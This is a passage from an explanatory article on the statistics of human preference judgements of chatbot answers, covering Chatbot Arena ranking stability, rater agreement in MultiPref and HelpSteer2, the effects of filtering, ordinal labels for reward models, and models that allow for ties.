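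In its version of the 2025 votes, Stanford AIMS Lab merges the options differently, scoring a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and both a loss and "both are bad" as 0. This works if the score means "this model gave the better answer, and it was acceptable". But it would measure agreement poorly, because a person who rejected both answers would seem to agree with one who thought the second model had won.

### Why rankings can be stable when votes are not

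A ranking can be reliable even when people agree only modestly on single battles, as long as the errors are random. Suppose the better of two models wins only 52% of decisive votes, and every prompt splits people in the same 52 to 48 ratio. Two people would then agree 50.1% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But the margin of error on the win rate is roughly 98 percentage points divided by the square root of the number of votes, so it shrinks as votes come in.

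| Decisive votes | Margin of error | Chance that the better model leads |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 66% |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 90% |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | Over 99.9% |

After 10,000 votes the ranking is practically certain, even though a single vote is almost useless for predicting the next person's opinion.

Random mistakes increase the number of votes needed to tell which model leads, but they don't change which one it is. Suppose visitors would prefer model A 60% of the time if they read carefully, but press the wrong button on one vote in five. A's win rate drops to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56%. A still leads, but it takes nearly three times as many votes to be equally sure of it. Something like this may have happened in the relabelling study, where GPT-4-Turbo won comfortably with both groups but did worse with the public than with the experts. If the experts' average was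 right, random mistakes on 9% of the Llama votes and 13% of the GPT-3.5 votes would explain the difference.

Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and usually waits for more, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. That is enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank the leaders. Gemini 4 Carbon's seven-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026 corresponds to winning about 51% of decisive votes between them. Confirming a lead that small would take around 9,500 direct votes, though each model's battles against others also help. Arena therefore publishes a range of possible ranks next to each model's position.

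*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* shows that a narrow lead can depend on very few votes. Removing 0.003% of Chatbot Arena's votes, which would be about seven in a set of 240,000, changed the top model. This is a worst case because the method searches for the most damaging votes to remove. Losing seven votes at random would almost never change the top model.

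The calculation also treats votes as independent, but around 30% of the votes in the 2025 release came later in a conversation, from a person who had already voted. The true margins are therefore probably a little wider.

A single vote is also much more informative about the two models when nearly everyone prefers the same answer than when preferences are evenly split. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a language model to predict which prompts will produce clear preferences, then favour those prompts and correct for the uneven selection. They could rank a full set of models with about 7% to 22% of the usual number of comparisons.

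### Errors that people share

Collecting more votes does not correct a bias that voters share. Suppose careful readers would prefer model B 52% of the time, but in one battle in ten the voter picks the longer answer, and A's answers are always longer. A's win rate is then 0.9 × 48% + 0.1 × 100% = 53.2%. B might still lead by luck after 100 votes, but A would almost certainly lead after 10,000, so the extra votes would make people more confident in the wrong ranking.

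Agreement figures would not reveal this length bias. If people split 48 to 52 on the remaining battles, two people would agree about 50% of the time on those and always on the battles decided by length. The bias would raise overall agreement from 50% to 55%.

Real voters seem to prefer long answers. On Scale AI's leaderboard, an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (word fragments) shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Some of this preference may be justified, since a longer answer can be more complete. Arena adjusts for style by adding the differences in length, headings and lists to its Bradley-Terry model, so that a chatbot gets less credit for wins that its style would explain. The adjustment can't separate padding from useful detail, and it works only for features that are measured.

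A habit that voters share distorts a ranking only if it favours some models over others. Arena found that visitors in its converted chats favoured the answer on the left. If every model appeared on the left equally often, that habit would help and hurt each one equally and would act like random error. Arena also found that models had an advantage when a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the chat, a bias that would not cancel out. It now corrects for both.

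Factual errors are harder to correct for, because a visitor who asks a question often doesn't know the answer. In July 2026, Arena reported that it had used AI search agents to check more than 2 million claims from its battles. In the text battles, 87% of the claims were true. Models that visitors preferred were only slightly more accurate, and Arena calls preference and accuracy "largely orthogonal", meaning nearly unrelated. Most of the top models lost points when accuracy counted towards their score. Arena now offers an optional ranking that gives accuracy a 25% weight.

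The same limit applies when a model stands in for human voters. Arena has trained a reward model on millions of its votes to score new models before enough people have tried them. Its ranking correlates above 0.98 with the ranking from live votes, which is good evidence that it predicts how visitors will vote. But a reward model trained on these votes would also learn any bias the voters share, so the high correlation is no evidence that the preferred answers are correct. The 2024 experts provided a better test of correctness, even with only 160 battles per pairing, because they fact-checked the answers.

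## Five-point scales: how reliably people report the strength of a preference

MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets built for training reward models, have several raters per pair, unlike Chatbot Arena. They also record how strongly each rater preferred one answer.

In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. They chose the better answer or a tie, and if they chose an answer, they said whether it was significantly or only slightly better, which amounts to a five-point comparison scale. In HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each of about 12,000 pairs, but they scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues subtracted one score from the other to get a comparison, counting a difference of one point as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

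Quadratic weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The HelpSteer2 figure includes pairs with high disagreement, which the dataset's original public release left out.

### What these kappas mean in percentages

Neither kappa can be set directly beside MT-Bench's 63% and 81%, but the bell-curve model of raters' impressions gives a rough conversion. If the raters had the same voting habits as those in the invented table, the two kappas would correspond to correlations of about 0.30 and 0.43 between raters' impressions. The model then predicts these agreement figures:

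| Estimated agreement between two raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point | 27% | 30% |
| Three-way | 45% | 50% |
| Three-way, ties dropped | 64% | 70% |

The graduate students in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study provide a check on this method, because they also voted on a five-point scale and their three-way agreement is known. Their quadratic kappa was 0.43, from which the model predicts 51% agreement with ties and 73% without. The actual figures were 59% and about 72%. The estimates without ties are therefore probably close, but those with ties may be several points too low, because real raters agree on ties more often than the model predicts.

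Even allowing for that, the raters in both datasets seem to have agreed much less than the MT-Bench experts did. The scale can't fully explain the gap, which remains when the votes are collapsed and ties are dropped. Agreement was probably also easier in MT-Bench because the models were unevenly matched and raters could skip questions.

### Different ideas of "much better"

Some disagreement on a five-point scale comes only from how people use the labels. Suppose Ana and Ben have identical impressions of 100 pairs. Both prefer A on 40, prefer B on 40 and call the other 20 ties. Ana says "much better" for the stronger half of her preferences, while Ben says it for only the strongest eighth of his. They agree on every winner and every tie, but they give the same five-point rating on only 70 of the 100 pairs.

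But their quadratic kappa is 0.90. Even if Ana called every preference "much" and Ben called every preference "slight", their kappa would still be 0.80. Different uses of "much" therefore can't alone explain kappas as low as 0.268 and 0.389. Most of the shortfall must come from people preferring different answers, or from one person seeing a difference where another sees none.

Strength labels can also differ between datasets because the researchers define them differently. Zhang and colleagues call a pair "diverging" if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. That definition covers 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. Pairs in which raters significantly preferred opposite answers (11% and 15% of all pairs) make up about 28% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref but 63% in HelpSteer2.

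HelpSteer2 recorded a significant preference when a rater gave one answer a 5 and the other a 3. Some of these raters might have picked "slightly better" if they had chosen a label themselves, so the results don't necessarily mean that HelpSteer2's raters held stronger opinions.

Disagreement on a pair also becomes more likely as more people rate it. Suppose everyone has the same taste but each rater names the wrong winner 10% of the time. At least two raters will then pick opposite winners on 27% of pairs with three raters, 34% with four and 41% with five. HelpSteer2 averaged about 3.4 raters and MultiPref had four, so part of the gap between 24% and 39% would exist even if the raters were equally reliable.

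### How filtering raises kappa

Published kappas for this kind of data are often much higher than 0.268 or 0.389, usually because the researchers calculated them after removing disagreements.

In Dsouza and Kovatchev's data, the two students' votes were three or four steps apart on 13% of pairs, meaning they preferred different answers and at least one of them felt strongly. Removing those pairs raises quadratic kappa from 0.43 to 0.72, but it raises three-way exact agreement only from 59% to 67%, because that measure counts a wide gap the same as any other disagreement.

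The builders of HelpSteer2 did much more. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, report a quadratic kappa for helpfulness that rose from 0.465 in the first round of collection to 0.706 after improvements and 0.791 in the final dataset. (These kappas describe the scores of single answers, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.389 for comparisons.) Along the way, they:

- clarified the guidelines, for instance on how to judge helpfulness when the prompt is unclear;
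- added two raters when the first three differed widely, and kept only the three who agreed most;
- had their vendor remove raters who consistently disagreed with others;
- dropped about 10% of the samples, where the remaining scores still differed by more than two points.

Only the clearer guidelines could make people agree more. The other steps changed whose annotations counted, and by the end they had removed about half of them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some differences between raters come from subjectivity or personal preference, not misunderstanding.

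The same raters also compared the two answers directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale with six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The researchers left out a tie option to discourage raters from choosing a neutral answer and to make them look harder for small differences. Raters could also mark both answers as invalid, and the researchers excluded those votes.

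The scale ran from −3 to 3 without a zero, and the raw kappa was 0.489. The researchers then kept the three most similar votes on each pair and removed the 10% of pairs where even those votes were more than two points apart. Kappa rose to 0.843. Finally, they removed pairs whose average vote rounded to zero, 22% of those left, and kappa rose to 0.878.

Random votes would produce nearly the same two figures. Suppose three raters press the six buttons at random. Three votes for the same answer are never more than two points apart, so they always pass the filter. If the votes are split between the answers, they pass only when all three are "slightly better". Of the 216 possible combinations, 60 pass: 27 with every vote for Response 1, 27 with every vote for Response 2, and 6 that are split. Quadratic kappa among those 60 is 0.83. The averages of the six split combinations all round to zero,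 and removing these combinations raises kappa to 0.86.

The real votes were clearly not random, since the raw kappa was well above zero and the filter would have removed 72% of the random pairs, against 10% of the real ones. That comparison makes the real raters look slightly better than they were, because some of their pairs had five votes, and such pairs always pass the filter since at least three of the five votes must favour the same answer. But a filtered kappa is a poor measure of how well people agreed, because careful raters and random ones get almost the same score. The raw kappa and the share of pairs removed are much more informative.

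Raters chose opposite winners on about 30% of all pairs. These are the pairs that failed the first filter or whose average rounded to zero, since votes for the same answer always pass both checks. On the remaining pairs, the three votes always favour the same answer, so direction agreement in the final dataset is 100% by construction.

The larger successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has 40,476 pairs and a quadratic kappa above 0.8 in each of its four subsets. If it filtered votes in a similar way, the same caution applies to those kappas.

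### Taste or error?

Zhang and colleagues examined diverging pairs by hand to find out what the raters might have disagreed about. They developed ten categories from 100 pairs in each dataset, and three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each. A pair could belong to several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Possible cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
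|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
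| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and got answers of 356 and 53 words. People may prefer the long answer if they want help deciding, or the short one if they want a quick opinion. The last category covers mistakes in the chatbot's answer, which some raters may have missed or considered less serious than others did.

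Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences influence more than 75% of the disagreements, and that researchers are wrong to treat disagreement as simple noise. If they are right, taking the majority vote discards the preferences of a minority who read the answers just as carefully. An LLM judge that always picks a winner also discards those preferences. In their tests on MultiPref, an LLM judge named a winner on 74% of diverging pairs, about as often as on pairs where raters agreed on the winner (73%).

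The taxonomy is good evidence that reasonable people could disagree about these answers, but weaker evidence that these raters disagreed because of taste. The researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and answers, without asking the raters. Two answers to the same question usually differ in length or format, so a reader could find a plausible cause for many disagreements that were due to inattention. It would help to know how often the same features appear in pairs where everyone agreed. The labels are also somewhat subjective, as the three researchers' kappas with one another were only 0.59 and 0.58.

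Dsouza and Kovatchev's study gives some reason to doubt that stable tastes explain most disagreement. Their students judged the same 720 pairs twice, once by scoring each answer and once by comparing the two. If two students had lasting differences in taste, they should have disagreed on many of the same items both times. But the size of their disagreement correlated only 0.2 between the two formats, and the sets of items with the widest disagreements overlapped by 25%, compared with perhaps 10% to 15% by chance.

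Dsouza and Kovatchev think the two formats may measure somewhat different things, so people's disagreements would depend on the question they are asked. Random error would also produce a low correlation. Either way, the result does not fit well with the idea that most disagreements come from fixed differences in taste over particular answers.

### Asking the same person again

Repeat votes are a more direct test, because they can separate lasting tastes from guessing.

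In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier votes. They preferred the same answer more often when their original preference was strong:

| Original vote | Same answer preferred after three days | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

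There are too few votes to establish that people are more consistent about strong preferences, though we would expect them to be. The difference is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because all the votes came from ten people.

The rate for slight preferences, 17 out of 29 (59%), is also less bad than it looks. A person who switched to "about the same" counted as inconsistent, so the guessing rate is below 50%. Participants in the full study called a tie on 18% of pairs, and someone who voted at random but called ties that often would repeat the same answer only 41% of the time. But the margin of error on 17 out of 29 is wide enough to include 41%. The researchers tested their models only on the "much better" votes because they considered the slight ones too inconsistent. This is cautious, but the repeat test only weakly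 supports it.

Error large enough to explain the 68% could also produce many apparent clashes of taste in a dataset, even if everybody wanted the same thing. Suppose there are no ties, and everyone has a fixed preference on every pair but names the wrong answer in one vote out of five. A person's two votes on a pair would then match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and so would the votes of two people with identical tastes. With four such raters per pair, as in MultiPref, at least one would oppose another on 59% of pairs. That is more than the 39% Zhang and colleagues found, although their definition leaves out pairs with only slight preferences.

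The memory study's ten participants are too few to show that MultiPref's disagreements are mostly error. They also judged answers to their own past questions, and their mood or needs may have changed in three days. Other raters have been more consistent. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, experts who compared paintings gave the same verdict on repeated pairs 78% to 93% of the time, though they saw the repeats during the same phase of the work, sometimes only about ten pairs later.

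Taste and error are probably both large causes of disagreement between raters, but the existing evidence can't establish how much each contributes. The best evidence would be repeat votes from several people on the same chatbot answers, to see whether they contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another.

### Does a strong preference predict other people's votes?

If "much better" reflects a difference between the answers, and not just how one rater uses the label, other people should be more likely to choose the same winner. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3 in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*. According to NVIDIA, which released the dataset, it includes the individual preferences of up to three raters per pair. Khorasani and colleagues set aside one rater's vote at a time and checked whether it favoured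 the same answer as the other votes.

When the other raters' preferences were slight on average, the remaining vote agreed with them 96.4% of the time. When their preferences were stronger, it agreed in all 3,929 cases. Khorasani and colleagues point out that these rates are so high partly because the test covers only cases where the other raters all chose the same winner.

A perfect score also suggests that filtering may have guaranteed the result. Suppose HelpSteer3 excluded any pair whose votes were more than two points apart, as HelpSteer2-Preference did. If the other raters' average strength is above 1.5, at least one of them must have said "better" or "much better". Any vote for the opposite answer would then be at least three points away, so the pair would have been excluded. Opposing votes could remain only where everyone's preference was slight, which is where the test found them.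 The audit would have to use unfiltered votes to show that strong preferences are more widely shared.

HelpSteer2-Preference hints that slight preferences are easier to sway. Raters favoured the second answer on 41.6% of pairs and the first on 36.5%. Slight preferences account for 3.7 points of that 5.1-point gap, with 18.5% of pairs slightly favouring the second answer and 14.8% the first. The second answer may have been better more often, since it also got higher helpfulness scores. But if raters tended to favour whichever answer they read last, that tendency would probably show up most in close decisions like these.

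*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), which used MultiPref's labels for training, calls self-reported strength "inherently noisy". That seems fair, though noisy labels can still carry some information.

### Scores and comparisons of the same items

HelpSteer2 derives preference strength from two separate scores, while MultiPref's raters report it directly. Comparing the two datasets can't show which method produces more agreement, because they also differ in their prompts, answers and raters. The painting study in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* removed those differences. Five experts in each of three categories of Chinese painting scored 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared 612 pairs of the same paintings, choosing A, B or a tie. They did this for five qualities, such as composition and colour.

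All five experts chose the same option on 42.4% of pairs, but gave the same score to only 5.7% of paintings. These raw results are hard to compare because the scores had five options and the comparisons three, and because judging a pair is a different task from scoring one painting.

The researchers therefore turned each expert's scores into comparisons of the same 612 pairs, counting equal scores as ties, and calculated agreement the same way for both methods.

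| Agreement on the same pairs | Direct comparisons | Derived from scores |
|---|---|---|
| All five experts agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| At least four of five agree | 65.6% | 52.7% |
| Two experts agree (estimated range) | 63–70% | 53–62% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.373 | 0.306 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. The range for two experts is calculated from the two rows above it. When exactly four of five experts agree, 6 of the 10 possible pairs match. When fewer than four agree, 2 to 4 pairs match, depending on how the votes split.

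Converting the scores raised unanimity from 5.7% to 28.7% without any expert changing their mind. The remaining 14-point gap is a fairer measure of direct comparison's advantage. Kappa was higher for direct comparisons in 12 of the 15 combinations of category and quality.

Part of that advantage may come from practice. The experts finished all their scores first and rested for two days before making the comparisons, so they knew the paintings better the second time. The researchers chose this order to keep the comparisons from influencing the scores, and acknowledge that familiarity may have had some effect. The comparisons also took about 108 hours in total, against 7 for the scores.

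For chatbot answers, the closest equivalent is Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, where the advantage was smaller and depended on the treatment of ties:

| Agreement between two students | Direct comparisons | Derived from scores |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way | 59% | 54% |
| Weighted kappa, three-way | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Opposite winners | 19% | 14% |
| Ties dropped | About 72% | About 78% |

The last row is an estimate that assumes ties made up about 20% of votes in both formats, which roughly matches the researchers' description. Students agreed more often when they compared answers directly, but with ties excluded, they agreed more often when the comparison was derived from their scores. Deriving comparisons from scores led to fewer cases where two students had opposite winners, but more where only one of them had a tie. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that direct comparisons were of higher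 quality.

The painting study's method also applies to chatbots. Researchers who want to know whether people agree more on scores or on comparisons should convert both to the same options before measuring agreement. The size of the result may differ, though, because the painting experts had specialist training and a detailed rubric for each quality, while Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined. Their students may have interpreted the word differently, and neither format would fix that.

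Like the LLM judge described earlier, people can prefer one of two answers with equal scores. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of such cases. Preferences and scores matched better when the differences were larger, and 93.4% of the strongest preferences had a score gap of three or four points. The overall correlation between preferences and score differences was 0.90.

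That correlation probably overstates how well one person's scores predict their comparisons. HelpSteer2's raters scored both answers and then compared them in the same task, so they could easily keep the two consistent. The researchers also averaged and filtered the votes before calculating the correlation. The correlation without filtering was 0.55 for Dsouza and Kovatchev's students, who did the two tasks at different times.

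## What finer scales add, and what they cost

On the invented 100-pair table, agreement falls from 79% to 42% as the number of options grows. This drop alone doesn't make the five-point scale the worst format, because exact agreement doesn't measure how much detail the ratings contain. A match on one of five options is more informative than a match on one of two, and even a near miss on a fine scale helps to predict what the other rater thought.

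Mutual information measures how much knowing one rater's vote reduces the uncertainty about the other's. Its unit is the bit, which is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If two raters always chose the same answer, half the time A and half the time B, they would share 1 bit per comparison. If they voted independently, they would share none. The formula has one term for each cell in the table of votes:

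mutual information = sum of p(i, j) × log2[p(i, j) / (p(i) × p(j))]

Here p(i, j) is the share of pairs on which rater 1 chose option i and rater 2 chose option j, p(i) is the share on which rater 1 chose i, and p(j) is the share on which rater 2 chose j. In the invented table, both raters voted "A much better" on 7% of pairs, against 2.25% expected by chance. The ratio is 3.1, and its log2 is 1.64, so this cell adds 0.07 × 1.64 = 0.11 bits. Cells with fewer votes than chance predicts subtract from the total.

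| Invented table | Agreement | Mutual information per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Three-way, ties dropped | 79% | 0.18 bits |
| Three-way | 62% | 0.22 bits |
| Five-point | 42% | 0.31 bits |

The raters share 0.27 bits per pair once ties are dropped, but only 68% of the pairs remain, so they share 0.18 bits per original comparison. So agreement falls from row to row while the shared information rises.

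The five-point votes add 0.09 bits of information to the three-way votes. About a third of that helps predict whether the other rater chose A, B or a tie. When one rater voted "A much better", the other preferred A on 12 of 15 pairs (80%), compared with 15 of 25 (60%) after "A slightly better". The other two thirds helps predict only how strongly the other rater felt, which doesn't help a researcher who will use only the winner.

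These figures treat the table's percentages as exact. In a real sample of 100 pairs, chance alone would make two unrelated raters appear to share about 0.12 bits on the five-point scale and 0.03 in the three-way format. That difference is as large as the five-point scale's advantage here, so a reliable comparison would need many more pairs or a correction for sample size.

### Merging old votes and collecting new ones

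Merging options can never increase mutual information. The three-way votes can be worked out from the five-point votes, so they contain no extra information. Merging preserves all the mutual information only if the distinction it removes didn't help predict the other rater's vote, for instance because people chose between "much" and "slightly" at random.

This rule compares two versions of the same votes, so it does not guarantee that people given five buttons will provide more information than people given two. Those with five buttons may get tired, or think so much about how strongly they prefer an answer that they pay less attention to which one is better. The grading-scale study described earlier suggested that the scale can change people's judgements.

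In the search-engine experiment with and without a tie button, the three-button format may have captured more information. On the pairs where TREC's assessors preferred one page, the two-button verdicts matched that preference more often. But the three-button verdicts carried about 0.36 bits of information about TREC's preference, compared with about 0.30 for the two-button verdicts. The tie button separated many of the guesses from the real judgements. Both figures assume that TREC preferred the left and right pages equally often, and the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance or to differences between the two groups of workers.

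### Preferences as numbers between 0 and 1

Developers often collect detailed votes and then discard the detail. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta's Llama team recorded four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". For training, the team merged the top two levels and dropped votes at the other two.

Liu and colleagues propose keeping every vote and turning it into a number. A vote for A becomes 1, a vote for B becomes 0 and a tie becomes 0.5, with milder preferences in between. They make one assumption, which is that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A, whatever the scale. Suppose that share is 80%. If voters use only the labels closest to 0.8, the three formats look like this:

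| Possible labels | Votes on this pair | Variance | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 80% choose 1, 20% choose 0 | 0.16 | 68% |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 60% choose 1, 40% choose 0.5 | 0.06 | 52% |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 20% choose 1, 80% choose 0.75 | 0.01 | 68% |

The average is 0.8 in each row, but the variance, which is the average squared distance from 0.8, falls by a factor of 16. One five-level label therefore estimates the 80% as precisely as 16 binary labels. Agreement falls to 52% and then returns to 68%, so a finer scale doesn't always lower it. If the five labels were 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, everyone would choose 0.8 and agreement would be 100%.

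This is the best case for finer scales. The assumption would also hold if voters ignored the middle labels and chose only 0 or 1, but then the extra options would add nothing.

The reward model learns from these numbers through a standard loss function, in which r is the score it gives an answer and σ is the logistic function that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

loss = −Z × log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − Z) × log σ(r(B) − r(A))

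With a label Z of 1 or 0, this is ordinary Bradley-Terry training. A tie counts half towards each answer. Because the loss is linear in Z, its average depends only on the average label. With unlimited data, all formats that satisfy the assumption would therefore lead to the same reward model, so finer labels help only because real datasets are limited.

Liu and colleagues show this using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit noise. To calculate it, one attaches a random plus or minus sign to each training example and finds the model whose losses most closely match the signs. A closer match means a greater risk that training will fit chance patterns in the data.

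They prove that this complexity is never higher with finer labels than with binary ones, if both satisfy the assumption. This is because a weighted coin toss can turn any finer label into a binary one. For example, 0.75 becomes 1 with 75% probability and 0 otherwise. The toss preserves the average but adds noise, which can only give the models more to fit.

The theorem is weaker than the paper's phrase "always better than binary" suggests. It proves only that finer labels are no worse on this measure, which is an upper limit on the error on new data. It also doesn't guarantee that five levels are at least as good as three unless random rounding could turn the five-level labels into the three-level ones, as in the example above.

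### What the four-format experiment tested

Liu and colleagues then trained reward models on four kinds of labels. They started with a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons that had only binary labels. To get finer labels, they used an existing reward model with 27 billion parameters to estimate the probability that one answer was better than the other. The first kind of label was that probability itself (the "oracle" label). The other three came from randomly rounding it to five, three or two levels. The five levels were 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.

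The researchers trained two small models, each five times per format, and measured how often the trained models picked the better answer. They tested them on held-out comparisons from the same dataset and on RewardBench, a separate benchmark for reward models.

| Labels | Llama 1B, same dataset | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same dataset | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
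| Five-level | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three-level | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

Almost all the benefit came from adding a middle level. Going from two levels to three raised accuracy on RewardBench by more than three points for both models, while going from three to five added less than one point for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma. On the original dataset, accuracy was nearly the same across formats.

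No person used any of these scales, and the random rounding guaranteed that the labels satisfied the assumption. The experiment therefore shows what finer labels could achieve if people used them perfectly. Some of the gain may also come from copying a strong model. The 27-billion-parameter model ranked first on the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, and finer labels preserve more of the information in its scores.

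Another test varied the share of ties while keeping the number of training examples at 32,768. With 25% to 75% ties, accuracy on the original dataset was up to about two points higher than with none. On RewardBench, it ranged from about one point lower to almost two points higher. The models did about as well even when ties replaced three quarters of the decisive labels. Training only on ties failed because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

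### Do real raters satisfy the assumption?

Liu and colleagues call their assumption "wisdom of the crowd", after Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox. The average of 787 guesses was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Averaging works when people's errors cancel out, but it can't remove an error caused by the scale.

For ties, the assumption seems to be nearly right. If it were exactly right, people would score the same with and without a tie button, counting each tie as half right. In the dot-counting experiment, the two scores were 1.4 points apart.

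The assumption is much less plausible for degrees of preference. Suppose everyone thinks A is slightly better. The share of people who prefer A is 100%, so the average label should be 1. But if people use the scale as its wording suggests, they will all vote "A slightly better", and the average will be 0.75. The votes are a reasonable record of how much better A is, but they don't measure how many people prefer it.

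Liu and colleagues suggest changing the instructions so that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that answer. That would give the labels a clear meaning, but raters would have to predict other people's opinions instead of giving their own, and those with unusual tastes would have to vote against their own preferences. The researchers did not test these instructions on people.

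The assumption also requires the raters to represent the population. The comparison of experts and crowdworkers on MultiPref showed that two groups can each be unanimous and still choose opposite winners. A finer scale would not fix this disagreement between groups.

### Models with a place for ties

An alternative to assigning each label a number is to model how people choose a label. In the Bradley-Terry model, answers A and B have strengths a and b, and A wins with probability a/(a + b). This model does not allow ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, explain the two classic extensions that do.

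Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that judges can't perceive very small differences and call a tie when the difference falls below a threshold:

- P(A wins) = a / (a + νb)
- P(B wins) = b / (b + νa)
- P(tie) = (ν² − 1)ab / [(a + νb)(b + νa)]

The parameter ν (the Greek letter nu) sets how common ties are, and a value of 1 gives the Bradley-Terry model. Davidson (1970) wanted the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to stay at a/b however many ties there are, which the Rao-Kupper model does not ensure:

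- P(A wins) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))
- P(B wins) = b / (a + b + ν√(ab))
- P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

In both models, ties are most likely when the answers are equally strong. To see the difference, suppose A is four times as strong as B and ν is set so that equally strong answers tie 20% of the time (ν = 1.5 for Rao-Kupper and 0.5 for Davidson).

| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's share, ties dropped | A's share, ties split |
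|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Rao-Kupper | 73% | 13% | 14% | 84% | 79% |
| Davidson | 67% | 17% | 17% | 80% | 75% |

Neither dropping ties nor splitting them is safe for every dataset. If Davidson's model describes people correctly, dropping ties does not distort the estimate of relative strength, but splitting them makes A look weaker than it is. If Rao and Kupper's model is right instead, dropping ties exaggerates A's lead and splitting them is almost correct.

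In *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) consider people who follow the Rao-Kupper model but have no tie button, so they choose at random whenever they would have called a tie. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model trained on these votes underestimates the strength of preferences. In the example above, it lowers A's estimated strength only slightly, from 4 times B's to about 3.8 times. They mostly used ν = 5, at which the bias is much larger, but two equal answers would then tie 67% of the time, and few datasets have so many ties.

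The threshold idea extends naturally to five points. Let d be the logarithm of a/b, which is positive when A is stronger, and add a second, higher threshold for "much better":

- P(A much better) = σ(d − c₂)
- P(A slightly better) = σ(d − c₁) − σ(d − c₂)
- P(about the same) = σ(d + c₁) − σ(d − c₁)

The probabilities for B are the same with the sign of d reversed. This is an ordered-category model, and with only the lower threshold c₁ it is the Rao-Kupper model. Suppose two equally strong answers get 20% ties and 15% "much better" votes each way. If A is instead four times as strong as B, the model predicts 41% for "A much better", 31% for "A slightly better", 13% ties, 10% for "B slightly better" and 4% for "B much better".

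Liu, Pan and colleagues object that these models are needlessly complicated for training, because a reward model only has to learn which answers people prefer, not how often they tie. They also worry about tuning the extra thresholds. But a researcher can estimate the thresholds from the votes, and can even give each rater their own, since one person's "slightly" may equal another's "much". Fixed labels such as 0.75 avoid the extra parameters, but the researcher has to choose their values in advance instead of estimating them from the votes.

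### Fitting ties on Chatbot Arena

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted such models to 1.37 million Arena votes, 20.4% of them ties, on 129 chatbots. They found that a single ν could not account for how much the tie rate varied between pairs of chatbots. Their "factored" model gives each chatbot its own set of numbers and combines two chatbots' sets to determine ν for that pair.

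| Rao-Kupper model | Parameters | Tie error, fitted votes | Tie error, held-out votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ν for all pairs | 130 | 103.5 | 67.4 |
| 10 tie factors | 1,419 | 23.1 | 32.1 |
| 20 tie factors | 2,709 | 16.8 | 66.4 |

The error is the typical gap between the predicted and actual number of ties for a pair of chatbots, with more weight on pairs that met often. The held-out set has only a tenth of the votes, so the last two columns are not on the same scale. Ten factors halved the error on the held-out votes. Twenty factors matched the fitted votes even better but overfitted, doing no better than a single ν on the held-out votes. The paper's introduction reports an improvement of "two orders of magnitude", but that appears to refer to each chatbot's overall tie rate in the fitted votes.

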